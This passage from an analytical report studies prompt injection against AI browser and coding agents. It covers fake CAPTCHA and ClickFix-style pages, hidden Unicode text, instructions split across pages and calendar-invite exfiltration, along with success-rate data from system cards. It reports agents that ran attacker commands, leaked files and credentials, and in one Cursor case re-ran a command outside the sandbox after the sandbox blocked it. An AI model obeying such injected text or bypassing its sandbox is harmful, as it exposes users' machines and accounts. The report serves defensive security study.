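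Most of the other results favour misjudgement. On the web tasks, GPT-4o often followed the pop-up's instruction under one headline and hardly ever under another, which we would not expect from simple confusion. This evidence is not decisive, because the successful headline repeated the user's own request, and a model that confuses its sources might be especially likely to mistake those words for the user's. The course registration experiment is clearer. The harmful step was on the form with no persuasive sentence, and more than half the attacks still succeeded.

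The "Authorize" pop-up is also hard to explain by confusion alone. Sonnet's written reasoning described the window as a security check by the computer, so it was wrong about where the window came from but did not attribute the request to the user. This is not proof, because Zhang and colleagues found that written reasoning can leave out what led to an action. But Opus rejected the same pop-up in every run, and its reasoning identified the deception.

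BioShocking shows that separating the two kinds of text would not be enough. The user had asked the agent to play the game, so following the page's instructions was part of the request. An agent that knew which words came from the user would still have had to judge that copying work credentials went beyond playing a game.

Ding and colleagues also found evidence that models don't always use the judgement they have. They took 50 tasks that Opus had failed in all three runs and added a standing instruction to identify and refuse harmful actions. Opus then failed 50% of the tasks, and Sonnet's failure rate fell from 98% to 84%. Part of Opus's improvement may be chance, because the researchers selected the tasks for its earlier failures. The instruction made no difference to one of the two open-source models and lowered the other's failure rate by only six percentage points.

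Misjudgement therefore better explains attacks that resemble a fake verification page, although confusion probably contributes to some of them. Either could explain PromptFix. The hidden text might have worked because the model mistook it for an instruction from its user, or because a CAPTCHA for AI agents seemed plausible. Guardio could have told the two apart by replacing the CAPTCHA story with a plain order to click.

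## How does a web page get from a click to running code?

PromptFix did not reach code execution, which browsers are designed to prevent. A page's scripts can change what the page shows and exchange data with websites, but the browser keeps them from starting programs or opening the user's documents.

Without an agent, an attacker has two main ways around these limits. One is to break out of the browser, which is difficult. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes how the security company XBOW combined three Chrome flaws into an attack that could run code on Windows. This took six days even with an AI model's help, and Google has since fixed all three flaws. The other way is to persuade a person to run the command, as ClickFix does. With an agent, the attacker can try to get the agent to run the command instead, which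 doesn't require a flaw in the browser.

### What an agent adds

The limits on a page's scripts still apply when an agent is reading the page, but the page's text can influence a program that has more access than the page does. How much more depends on the product.

A browser agent with no tools outside the browser can still reach the user's accounts. Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops one site's content from reading or interacting with another's. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026) compares seven agentic browsers and finds wide differences in what their agents can do with web pages. In the least restrictive ones, a malicious site that succeeds with a prompt injection can use the agent to bypass the policy and steal content from another site.

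Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* describes a demonstration in which Zenity's researchers asked Atlas, OpenAI's browser, to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden instructions on the page told the agent to open the user's logged-in WhatsApp account and message every contact, asking them to sign up too. The attack could then spread to anyone who passed the request to a similar agent. It took place entirely on web pages, and the attacker didn't need to run a program on the user's computer.

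To run code, an agent needs access to something outside the web page. The most direct route is a terminal, which a computer-use agent can open like any other program.

A computer-use agent can also open the files it downloads. The slide deck *Agentic ProbLLMs* (Rehberger, 2025) recounts an earlier test of Claude's computer-use feature. A web page contained one plain sentence asking the agent to download a supposed support tool and launch it. The agent did both, and the tool was malware that gave Rehberger remote control of the machine. Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating it as a new flaw, because its documentation already warned of such risks.

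Access to local files can cause harm even if no program runs. In the research on coding assistants that Help Net Security covered in October 2026, Forever Security put a malicious HTML file in a software project. When a developer opened the file through a link in Codex, VS Code or Claude Desktop, the page could read files elsewhere on the disk. On Forever's own machine, it collected login keys and other credentials, then sent them out.

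An attacker may be able to run code through an agent that can write files, because settings files control some of what programs do. Rehberger found that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot could write files without its user's consent, including files that controlled its own behaviour. An attacker could use this through prompt injection to run code on the developer's machine. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025.

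Coding assistants can often run commands, since developers use them to install software and test programs. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* describes tests in which Cursor blocked a direct attempt to inject a command through a post on GitHub but installed a malicious software package that came with a proposed code change. The package ran the attacker's code during installation. A safeguard that checks for suspicious commands can miss this attack because installing packages is routine in software development.

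*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) shows how much the outcome of an attack depends on the agent's tools. In a test on Claude in Chrome, a product review contained text that imitated one of the page's own buttons. The agent tried to click "Read More" but clicked the button for an immediate purchase instead. In a test on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the agent mistook an attacker's text for advice from the project's maintainer and ran a command that installed a malicious package. Both agents trusted text from an attacker, but this led to code execution only in the coding assistant.

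### The conditions for code execution

For a page's instructions to end in code execution, five conditions must all hold.

1. The agent reaches the attacker's content. The user may send it a link, or the content may be on a site the agent visits anyway.
2. The agent takes in the instruction. Text in the page code is no use to the attacker if the agent works only from a screenshot that doesn't show it.
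3. The model accepts the instruction and outputs the action the attacker wants.
4. The agent has a tool that can run code, either directly or by way of a file that another program will run.
5. Nothing blocks the action. The user might refuse to approve it, a sandbox might contain it, or security software might stop the command or the malware.

PromptFix met the first three conditions but did not test the last two.

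Rehberger's shorter list, the "AI Kill Chain", has three elements: prompt injection, a confused deputy and automatic tool invocation. A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Automatic tool invocation means that the agent uses a tool without waiting for the user's consent. Code execution doesn't strictly require this last element, because a user can also approve a malicious command by mistake.

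Because all five conditions must hold, a high success rate for one step doesn't mean the whole attack usually works. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent reads a page's instruction on every visit and accepts it on half of them, and that the remaining safeguards fail in a tenth of those cases. The attacker's command then runs on one visit in twenty. The share of agents that click a fake button is therefore a poor estimate of the share that would run malware.

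An attacker can also improve the odds of meeting these conditions by testing the attack in advance. Zenity developed its attack on Comet with two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and revised the text until it worked reliably with many ordinary user requests. An attacker can do all of this before contacting the real victim, and then needs to send only one invitation. Zenity notes that this rehearsal is noisy and gives a company a good chance to spot attackers.

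Splitting the instruction across pages can also make a model more likely to accept it. In Rehberger's tests, the coding agent Devin often refused when a single page contained the whole malicious request, but complied consistently when one page asked for the first part and sent the agent to another page for the rest.

An ordinary software flaw can remove some of the conditions. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-61613* describes one in Cursor's cloud agents, which work on a remote machine rather than the developer's own. If such an agent had a browser, a malicious page could run code on that machine by connecting to a control program there that required no password. The model only had to open the page, not accept an instruction. Cursor fixed the flaw on 31 March 2026.

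### AI ClickFix

Rehberger's AI ClickFix is the clearest published case of a fake verification page leading an agent to run a command. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using its computer-use feature. According to Embrace The Red, Rehberger wanted to know how an AI system would handle a trick that criminals were already using on people, and he changed it only slightly.

The page followed the usual ClickFix steps. When the agent clicked the verification button, a script copied a command to the clipboard and the page showed further instructions. These included a picture of the terminal's icon, which Rehberger had added so that the agent could find the terminal on the desktop. The agent opened the terminal, pasted the command and pressed Enter. The command fetched a script from Rehberger's website and ran it. The last step was to click "OK", after which a real attacker could show the visitor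 an ordinary web page.

Anyone watching the screen could have read all of these instructions, and a person familiar with ClickFix would probably have recognised the scam. Only the command was hidden. The script copied it to the clipboard without displaying it, so the agent pasted text it had not yet seen.

The attack doesn't seem to have depended on hiding the command, however. In another version, Rehberger put the command on the page as ordinary text and asked the agent to type it into the terminal, and reports that this also worked well. The model had to process every character of the command to type it, so it had the chance to recognise what it was about to run.

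Rehberger tried a few variations and reports that nearly all of them worked, but doesn't say how many attempts there were. Claude rarely refused, and when it did, it was probably because it recognised a CAPTCHA and tried to make the usual hand-off. The refusals almost disappeared after Rehberger changed some of the page's wording, which suggests that the model's caution depended on how the page was presented, much as PromptFix depended on a story about a special CAPTCHA.

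The demonstration met all five conditions, but in circumstances that favoured the attack. Rehberger chose the agent and the page and ran the test on a computer set up for it, and the written account mentions no request for a person's approval. Rehberger also recorded it before Claude 4 came out, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. The demonstration is good evidence that an agent could fall for a ClickFix attack in 2025, but it doesn't show how often a current model would run the command.

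### A command behind a button in Cursor

Forever Security's more recent finding involves Cursor, a coding assistant that many developers use. According to Help Net Security, the makers of Cursor and similar tools had relaxed some of the usual protections in their built-in browsers so that the AI could preview a project or read a tab's contents.

In the Cursor test, a web page showed the developer a harmless-looking button labelled "Start setup". Behind the button was a command meant for the agent. The agent read it and asked for permission to run it, which the developer could grant by pressing Enter once. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent ran it again outside the sandbox. The command opened Calculator, which security researchers often use as a harmless way to prove that they can run code. A real attacker could have launched any program with the developer's full rights.

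The developer approved this command. They could have read it and refused, but little in the situation suggested that it came from an attacker. They had just seen a page about setting something up, which often involves running commands, and the request came from an assistant they had chosen to use.

The attack doesn't work every time, and its success depends on which model the agent runs on, according to Help Net Security, which gives no success rate. Forever reported the flaw to Cursor on 10 September 2026, and Cursor patched it on 1 October without replying to the researchers.

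Like the ClickFix scam, the page got someone to approve a command under a false pretext, but the pretext was a software setup rather than a CAPTCHA. This probably suits a coding assistant better, since developers ask such tools to set up software far more often than to complete a CAPTCHA.

### PleaseFix and local files

Zenity presents PleaseFix as a successor to ClickFix. Help Net Security's *The vulnerability that turns your AI agent against you* explains that ClickFix tricks a user into a harmful action, while PleaseFix gets the user's agent to take one. The PleaseFix family announced in March 2026 included two attacks on Comet, neither of which needed to run code. One stole local files, and the other abused the agent's access to a password manager to steal passwords or take over the user's account there.

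The file attack began with a calendar invitation to a job interview. Zenity filled the top of the description with believable details, such as the interviewers' names and an agenda, then put the instructions for the agent below a long run of blank lines. A person could have found the instructions by scrolling down, so the text was not strictly invisible, but few people read an invitation that far.

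The user then asked Comet to accept the meeting. According to the instructions, the normal button was broken and the agent had to accept on another website. The text looked authoritative because it copied the format of Comet's internal reminders, which Zenity had learned by extracting the agent's standing instructions.

The other website belonged to the attacker and presented the rest of the task as a treasure hunt. Its instructions directed Comet to the folders on the user's computer, which a browser can display much like web pages. The agent looked through the folders and opened a file of dummy login details that Zenity had placed there for the test. It then put the file's contents into a web address and visited it, which sent them to the attacker's server.

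Zenity calls this technique "intent collision" because the agent merges the user's harmless request and the attacker's instructions into one plan. Zenity also calls the attack "zero-click", but the user had to ask Comet to accept the invitation. After that, Comet did not ask for further approval. In one version, Comet displayed a warning only after it had sent the data, and in another, which ran in the background, it gave no warning.

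Zenity reported the attack to Perplexity on 22 October 2025. Perplexity issued a fix on 23 January 2026 that stopped the agent from opening local files. Four days later, Zenity found a way around it using a different form of the file's address. Perplexity released a second fix on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed two days later that it worked. Zenity announced the attack in March, after the second fix was in place.

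Zenity later showed code execution. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* covers a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026, where a malicious calendar invitation took over a whole PC through Comet in about five seconds. This worked because Comet could write files on the computer as well as read them, a flaw Perplexity has since fixed. Another invitation sent the Copilot agent in Microsoft's Edge browser to a website that ran malware in the background. SC Media doesn't explain how the website did this, so it is unclear how much the agent contributed beyond opening the page.

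Zenity's summary lists five products and describes attacks that range from data theft to remote code execution on the victim's machine, but SC Media's account does not show that a web page could run code through all five. The researchers could not get Gemini in Chrome to interfere with local files, for example, and the attacks SC Media describes on Atlas and Claude's browser extension misused online accounts. Zenity sells security for AI agents, which is another reason to look at what happened in each product rather than at the most serious result.

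### Where the attack takes effect

A malicious file or command can affect only the machine it reaches, which may not be the user's. Guardio told The Hacker News that PromptFix also worked on ChatGPT's agent mode, which clicked the button as the page instructed. The downloaded file landed in the agent's virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's, whereas the same click in Comet put the file on the user's own disk.

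The separate machine protects the user's documents, but it may still contain passwords, access keys or source code. Embrace The Red warns that people often forget this when they isolate an agent. In the Cursor cloud flaw that Rapid7 describes, the attacker's code would have run in a sandbox away from the developer's computer, but it could still have reached the project's files and the session's credentials, including access to the developer's GitHub projects.

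The table compares the four main demonstrations.

| | PromptFix | AI ClickFix | Cursor finding | PleaseFix file attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it hide the instruction? | Yes, in invisible text | No, although the command went to the clipboard unseen | Yes, behind a button | Partly, below many blank lines |
| Did it pose as verification? | Yes, as a CAPTCHA | Yes | No, as a software setup | No, as a way to accept a meeting |
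| What happened? | The agent downloaded a harmless file | The agent ran a command that fetched and ran a script | The agent ran a command that opened Calculator | The agent read a local file and sent out its contents |
| Where? | On the user's computer with Comet, in a virtual machine with ChatGPT | In a terminal on Rehberger's test computer | On the developer's computer | In the browser, with access to the user's files |
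| Did a person approve the harmful step? | No | None mentioned | Yes, with one keypress | No |
| Did code run? | No | Yes | Yes | No |

### Has anyone combined all three elements?

No published test appears to combine invisible text, a fake verification page and code execution on the user's computer. Each of the four demonstrations in the table lacks at least one of these three elements.

Rehberger has also used invisible text, without a fake check, to make Google's coding agents Jules and Antigravity run code. The instructions were written in Unicode characters that a model can read but normally don't appear on a screen. In the Jules test, they were in a GitHub post that looked harmless to a person. Rehberger first reported to Google in February 2024 that its models follow instructions written this way, and wrote in December 2025 that the company had still not dealt with the problem in the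 models themselves.

Larger tests have mostly covered other combinations. *VPI-Bench* (2025), for example, contains 306 test cases for browser and computer-use agents, but its malicious instructions are visible on the page.

The closest match is an experiment in *A Whole New World* (2025). The researchers built a website that showed human visitors ordinary technical documentation. When the site detected an AI agent, it sent a different page, with a request to authenticate using a secret value stored on the computer and a suggested terminal command for looking it up. The researchers tested Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They report that the attack succeeded in all cases, but don't say how many times they tried it.

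This experiment hid its fake check and instructions from human visitors by serving agents a separate page, rather than by putting invisible text on the page people saw. The suggested command only read a secret and did not install or start a program of the attacker's. If the agent ran it, this was code execution in the narrow sense that a command chosen by the attacker ran on the machine, which falls short of the malware infection that a ClickFix scam aims for.

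An attacker can't simply add PromptFix's invisible text to AI ClickFix, because Claude's computer-use feature works mainly from screenshots, which would not show the text. Combining the two attacks requires an agent that can both read the page's text and run commands. Coding assistants with built-in browsers can do both, and the results from Cursor suggest that a fake verification check with invisible text could lead to code execution there. Whether this would work on a current version, and how often, is untested.

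## How often do such attacks succeed against current agents?

Guardio and Rehberger showed that a fake verification page could work on an agent, but neither published a success rate. The available figures come from broader tests of indirect prompt injection, mostly run by model developers or their partners. In the best recent results, every attack on a fully protected browser agent failed. Without that protection, about 4% of attempts against the same model succeeded, and some competing models appear considerably more vulnerable. Outside researchers have also bypassed protections in products from several large companies.

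Most of the evidence is about Anthropic's Claude models because Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. These figures appear in system cards, the documents in which a developer describes how it tested a new model.

### What a success rate counts

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, and the two can differ a lot. A scenario is a test case with its own task, setting and harmful goal. Suppose a tester makes 10 attempts in each of 10 scenarios and succeeds five times. The rate per attempt is 5%, but the rate per scenario is 10% if all five successes came in the same scenario and 50% if they came in five different ones.

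Other tests report the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. This chance grows with *k*, partly because a model can respond differently to the same page on different runs.

Results also depend on how the attacks are chosen. A fixed test replays a list of known attacks. Anthropic warns in its card for Claude Opus 5 that such lists can give a false sense of security, since a model may resist familiar attacks and still fall for new ones. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to what the agent does. Some tests combine the two approaches by adapting attacks to one model and then replaying them on another.

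Finally, a test can cover the model alone or the model with its safeguards, the extra software that looks for attacks or blocks actions. Testing the model alone shows how well its training works, but users of the finished product normally have some safeguards too.

### Claude in the browser

In November 2025, Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with an automated attacker that combined many known injection techniques and had 100 attempts in each web environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded. The extension's original safeguards lowered the rate only to 7.6%, while a new set lowered it to 1.4%. Anthropic called even a 1% rate a "meaningful risk". Another Claude model judged the results. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, this judge may have counted some failed attacks as successes but missed almost no successful ones.

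By May 2026 this kind of test had become too easy. The automated attacks had a success rate close to zero against Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic hired professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find weaknesses. They produced attacks in 129 web environments that were more complex, and each model faced 10 attempts per environment. A program checked whether the harmful action had taken place.

The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. All the models used extended thinking, meaning they wrote out their reasoning before acting.

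| Model | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% | 76.0% | 23.6% | 46.5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 78.3% | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Opus 4.8, auto mode | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Mythos 5, auto mode | 29.7% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
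| Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0.93% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 5, auto mode | 3.7% | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |

The newer test used much stronger attacks, so Opus 4.8's 31.5% attack success rate does not mean that it was weaker than Opus 4.5, which had a rate of 8.0%. Within the newer test, newer and larger models were not always more resistant. About five times as many attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 as against the earlier Mythos Preview, and without safeguards, Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than the larger Opus 5.

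The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that the 0% applies only with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, switched on. The 3.7% applies to the model alone, which customers wouldn't use because Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test, always has some protection. But customers who leave auto mode off have less protection than in the test that produced the 0% result, and the Opus 5 card gives no browser figure for that case.

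The attacks may also have been less tailored to Opus 5 than a determined attacker's would be. Anthropic says the red-teamers adapted them to Opus 4.7 and then reused them on the other models. The Opus 5 test seems to use the same set, since both cards describe 129 environments and report identical results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards. If so, nobody refined the attacks against Opus 5 or auto mode, although the Opus 5 card lists the test among its adaptive ones.

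The sample is also small enough to miss rare vulnerabilities. If about 2% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would still contain none of them about once in 13 tries. The result is still a large improvement on Opus 4.7, against which these attacks succeeded in more than three-quarters of the scenarios without safeguards and in an eighth with safeguards.

Anthropic also held a one-week competition for Opus 4.8 with Gray Swan, a security company that runs contests in attacking AI models. Participants attacked the models directly in 12 scenarios without knowing which model they faced. Opus 4.8 was more resistant than Sonnet 4.6 but less resistant than Opus 4.7. When Anthropic published the Opus 5 card, it was still setting up a similar contest for that model.

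Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it simply as more resistant to injection than Opus 5. The company's cheaper models are also improving, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), which covers the October release of Claude Haiku 5.5.

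### Claude on a desktop

Computer-use agents matter more for ClickFix, because they can open a terminal. Here the results have swung widely from one model to the next.

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded far more often in some settings than in others, according to figures that VentureBeat, a technology news site, took from the February 2026 system card. When the model operated a desktop with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The rate rose to 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts.

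Later tests used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack tool, on 14 desktop scenarios with 200 attempts in each. Without safeguards and with extended thinking, 0.46% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.7, 7.14% against Opus 4.8 and 0.54% against Opus 5. At least one attempt succeeded in seven of the 14 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in one against Opus 5.

With so few scenarios, one result can change the rate noticeably. When Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4.8, the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight. The extra scenario went from no successes in 200 attempts to one, a difference Anthropic does not consider meaningful.

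### How training and safeguards lower the rate

Anthropic trains its models to resist injections through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. The company puts injections into simulated web pages and rewards the model for recognising the malicious instructions and refusing to follow them. Some of these instructions sound official or urgent, which makes them more persuasive than a crude order to ignore the user.

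The safeguards work separately from this training. One type, the probe, is a small detector that Anthropic trains on the model's internal representations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Probes check the content a tool returns, such as the text of a web page, and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. Anthropic said in November 2025 that its browser classifiers detect hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive interface elements, among other things.

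Auto mode adds a second layer, a classifier that examines the action the model is about to take and blocks it if it looks dangerous. An attack must get past both layers. If each layer missed one attack in 20, and the misses were independent, one attack in 400 would get past both.

Anthropic says the layers fail independently, but a fake verification page might weaken both at once. Its text can resemble the ordinary instructions on a real page, and the requested action may be a single click on a checkbox. The second layer would probably have a better chance of stopping a later step, such as running an unfamiliar command in a terminal.

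In Anthropic's results, how much training and safeguards each helped depended on the setting. On the desktop, most of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 came from the model itself. Probes lowered the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% of attempts to 5.11%. In the browser, safeguards cut the rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, and auto mode cut it further to 0.08%.

Stricter detectors also interrupt more legitimate work. The judge that Boisvert and colleagues tried in 2025 stopped every attack, but the agents completed none of the attacked tasks. In coding tests, Opus 4.8 with its safeguards resisted attacks slightly less well than Opus 4.7, which Anthropic defended as a better balance between security and false alarms.

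### Gray Swan's comparison of models

Gray Swan built a test that allows some comparison between companies. Its partners were Anthropic, other developers and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Participants in a competition looked for attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. The attacks were meant to cause harm that would be hard to undo, such as leaking private data, deleting files, compromising a system or making a payment. The final test contains 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models.

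Anthropic reports these chances of at least one success within 15 attempts:

| Model | Developer | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

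A single attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include safeguards, so this part of the set-up did not favour Claude. But Anthropic ran the comparison and sells the model that performed best in it. The test also replays existing attacks without adapting them to each model.

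### What repeated attempts add

The gap between the attack success rates after one attempt and after 15 helps show where a model is weak. If each attempt independently had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 in an older Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 10 attempts about 38% of the time, and success within 100 would be almost certain. The next table makes the same comparison for newer models.

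| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The reported success rates for repeated attempts are always lower than they would be if the attempts were independent, most likely because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that every attempt failed in 37% of the scenarios for Opus 4.5, and that each attempt in the other 63% had a 7.5% chance of success. The overall success rates would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 34% within 10 and 63% within 100, almost exactly the reported figures.

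Other explanations could also fit the results. The scenarios might range gradually from easy to hard, and in some where 100 attempts failed, an attack might succeed within 1,000. But a 4.7% chance of success in every scenario does not fit the results.

The exact success rates are less certain than the pattern. Anthropic and Gray Swan later corrected grading errors in the older test, and the Opus 4.6 card gives a success rate against Opus 4.5 of 16.5% within 100 attempts, about a quarter of the earlier 63%. The correction may not explain the whole difference, because the Opus 4.6 card covers only indirect injection, while the Opus 4.5 card also included a result that combined indirect and direct attacks.

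For Opus 5, the same two-group calculation would put all the successes in about 3% of the scenarios, or roughly one of the 28, where each attempt would have a 6% chance of succeeding. The published 0.2% is rounded, and two vulnerable scenarios would fit nearly as well. Fifteen attempts are also too few to show whether the rate would level off, as it did for Opus 4.5, or keep rising.

The desktop test of Opus 5 shows the same concentration without any modelling. The 0.54% rate corresponds to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario. About 7.5% of attempts in that scenario succeeded, while all 200 attempts in each of the other 13 failed. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, and in those 11 the attacker succeeded on more than 40% of attempts.

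An average success rate can therefore overstate or understate the risk in a given situation. Repeating an attack gains little in situations where agents resist it. But once an attacker finds a situation where agents are vulnerable, the same page may work on many visitors with similar tasks, and each of them faces a risk far above the average.

Anthropic argues that real attackers usually have a harder task than its testers, because they don't know the exact set-up and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is reasonable for attacks on a company's private system, but less reassuring for a consumer product that anyone can install and practise on, as Zenity did with Comet before demonstrating PleaseFix.

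### What other developers publish

Few comparable figures exist for products from other companies. VentureBeat compared the safety documents that four developers had published by about mid-2026. Anthropic reported injection tests for tool use, coding, computer use and the browser. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave one score, for known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Meta used AgentDojo, a public set of 97 agent tasks. The comparison does not cover Perplexity.

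Earlier documents had similar gaps. According to VentureBeat, the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 included scores on prompt-injection benchmarks but did not report browser results separately or show what happened after repeated attempts. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than its predecessors without giving absolute attack success rates.

A company may test its agent and keep the results private, so missing figures are not evidence of a weak product. Without them, however, outsiders cannot check whether browser agents from OpenAI, Google or Perplexity come near the results for Claude with auto mode. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

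### Outside tests of finished products

Independent researchers usually test whether they can break a product, not how often their attacks succeed. Zenity's August 2026 study, which includes the WhatsApp attack on Atlas, is the broadest recent example. Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam* reports that Zenity found more than 20 security problems in browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. Depending on the product, an attacker could reach local files, password managers or online accounts, or make purchases without the user's approval.

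The WhatsApp attack combined three tricks. The researchers exploited the fact that Atlas's filters were built to catch threats written in English. They also mixed their instructions with the user's real request and told the agent that it was in a test environment with fake WhatsApp users. A fixed list of older attacks might not include any of these tricks, let alone all three together.

In another experiment, Atlas put a tablet in the cart of a logged-in Amazon account, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to buy the tablet. The safeguards did not block this request, and Rufus made the purchase without needing any injected instruction.

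Zenity's researchers considered Atlas the best protected of the tools they tested, whereas Anthropic's models did much better than OpenAI's in Gray Swan's test. Both rankings can be right, because Zenity examined whole products, Gray Swan compared models, and the versions differed. The difference is a reason not to choose a browser agent by its model's injection score alone.

The security firm PromptArmor found another gap soon after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork in early 2026. VentureBeat reports that the attack began with a malicious file in a folder the user had connected to Cowork. Hidden instructions in the file led Claude to send confidential documents out through Anthropic's web address for developers, which Cowork's sandbox allowed. The attack worked on a Claude Haiku model and on Opus 4.5, the model with the 1.4% rate in Anthropic's browser test.

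These findings are compatible with low success rates. A researcher can change an attack until it works and then report that version, while a system card reports an average over many attacks, including poor ones. Even a 1% rate can matter to a company with millions of users. An attack that worked on only 0.1% of visits would still succeed about 100 times if 100,000 agents visited the page.

Outside tests also tend to cover older versions of the agents by the time they are published. Zenity reported its findings to OpenAI in January 2026, and OpenAI strengthened Atlas's protections before the study became public. OpenAI had also scheduled Atlas to close on 9 August, though it says the newer ChatGPT app has the same protections. LayerX's BioShocking tests, in which six tools gave up credentials, were older still. None of these tests shows that the same attacks would succeed against Opus 5 or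 Opus 5.5 in auto mode.

Some weaknesses lie outside the model. Comet's access to local files, which PleaseFix exploited, was a product decision, and so was the web address that Cowork's sandbox allowed. A model that resists more injections makes these weaknesses harder to exploit, but the attack success rate measured in a different set-up doesn't show whether they exist.

### Do the tests include fake verification pages?

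The descriptions of these tests don't mention fake CAPTCHAs or similar checks. Gray Swan's scenarios include system compromise, which is the goal of ClickFix attacks, and Anthropic's browser test includes attacks that reach the model through screenshots or page text. Either set might include a fake verification page, but neither has a separate reported result for one.

An overall success rate could hide a weakness to fake CAPTCHAs. If two of the 129 browser scenarios had used fake CAPTCHAs and both attacks had worked every time, they would have added only about 1.6 percentage points to the overall rate.

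One model's results can differ widely between types of attack. In Anthropic's desktop test, none of Shade's attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, even without safeguards, and 0.71% succeeded without extended thinking. In the study by Ding and colleagues, the same model clicked deceptive pop-ups in 44% of tasks.

The two tests measured different things. An agent failed a pop-up task if it clicked even once in three runs, while most injection tests count a failure only when the outcome is more harmful. The pop-ups also imitated messages from the computer, as a fake verification page imitates a real check, so a model that had learned to reject instructions from strangers might not have recognised that these came from one.

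Later Claude models may handle such pop-ups better, since Anthropic includes official-sounding instructions in its training and looks for deceptive interface elements. Measuring the success rate directly would require running fake verification pages many times against current agents, with their usual safeguards on, and counting clicks, downloads and executed commands separately. The published results for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 do not include such a count.

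## Are criminals using these attacks?

Criminals use ClickFix pages against people on a large scale, and some now put instructions for AI systems on live websites. As of October 2026, none of the main field reports, by Google, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, describes criminals combining the two in a fake verification page that targets an agent.

News coverage can make attacks on people sound like attacks on AI agents. Hackread's *Fake ChatGPT Atlas Browser Used in ClickFix Attack to Steal Passwords* reports a "ChatGPT Atlas browser attack", but the attackers distributed fake versions of the browser and used ClickFix on people, rather than targeting the agent in Atlas. Zscaler's *CXO Monthly Roundup* (2026) for July covers hidden instructions for AI agents alongside a ClickFix campaign that targeted people, using shared Claude chats as bait.

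### What scans of the web have found

Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Software first looked for common phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the matches were harmless, and many of those were in articles and research papers about prompt injection. Google then used its Gemini model to check whether each suspicious passage fit the page around it, and people reviewed the results.

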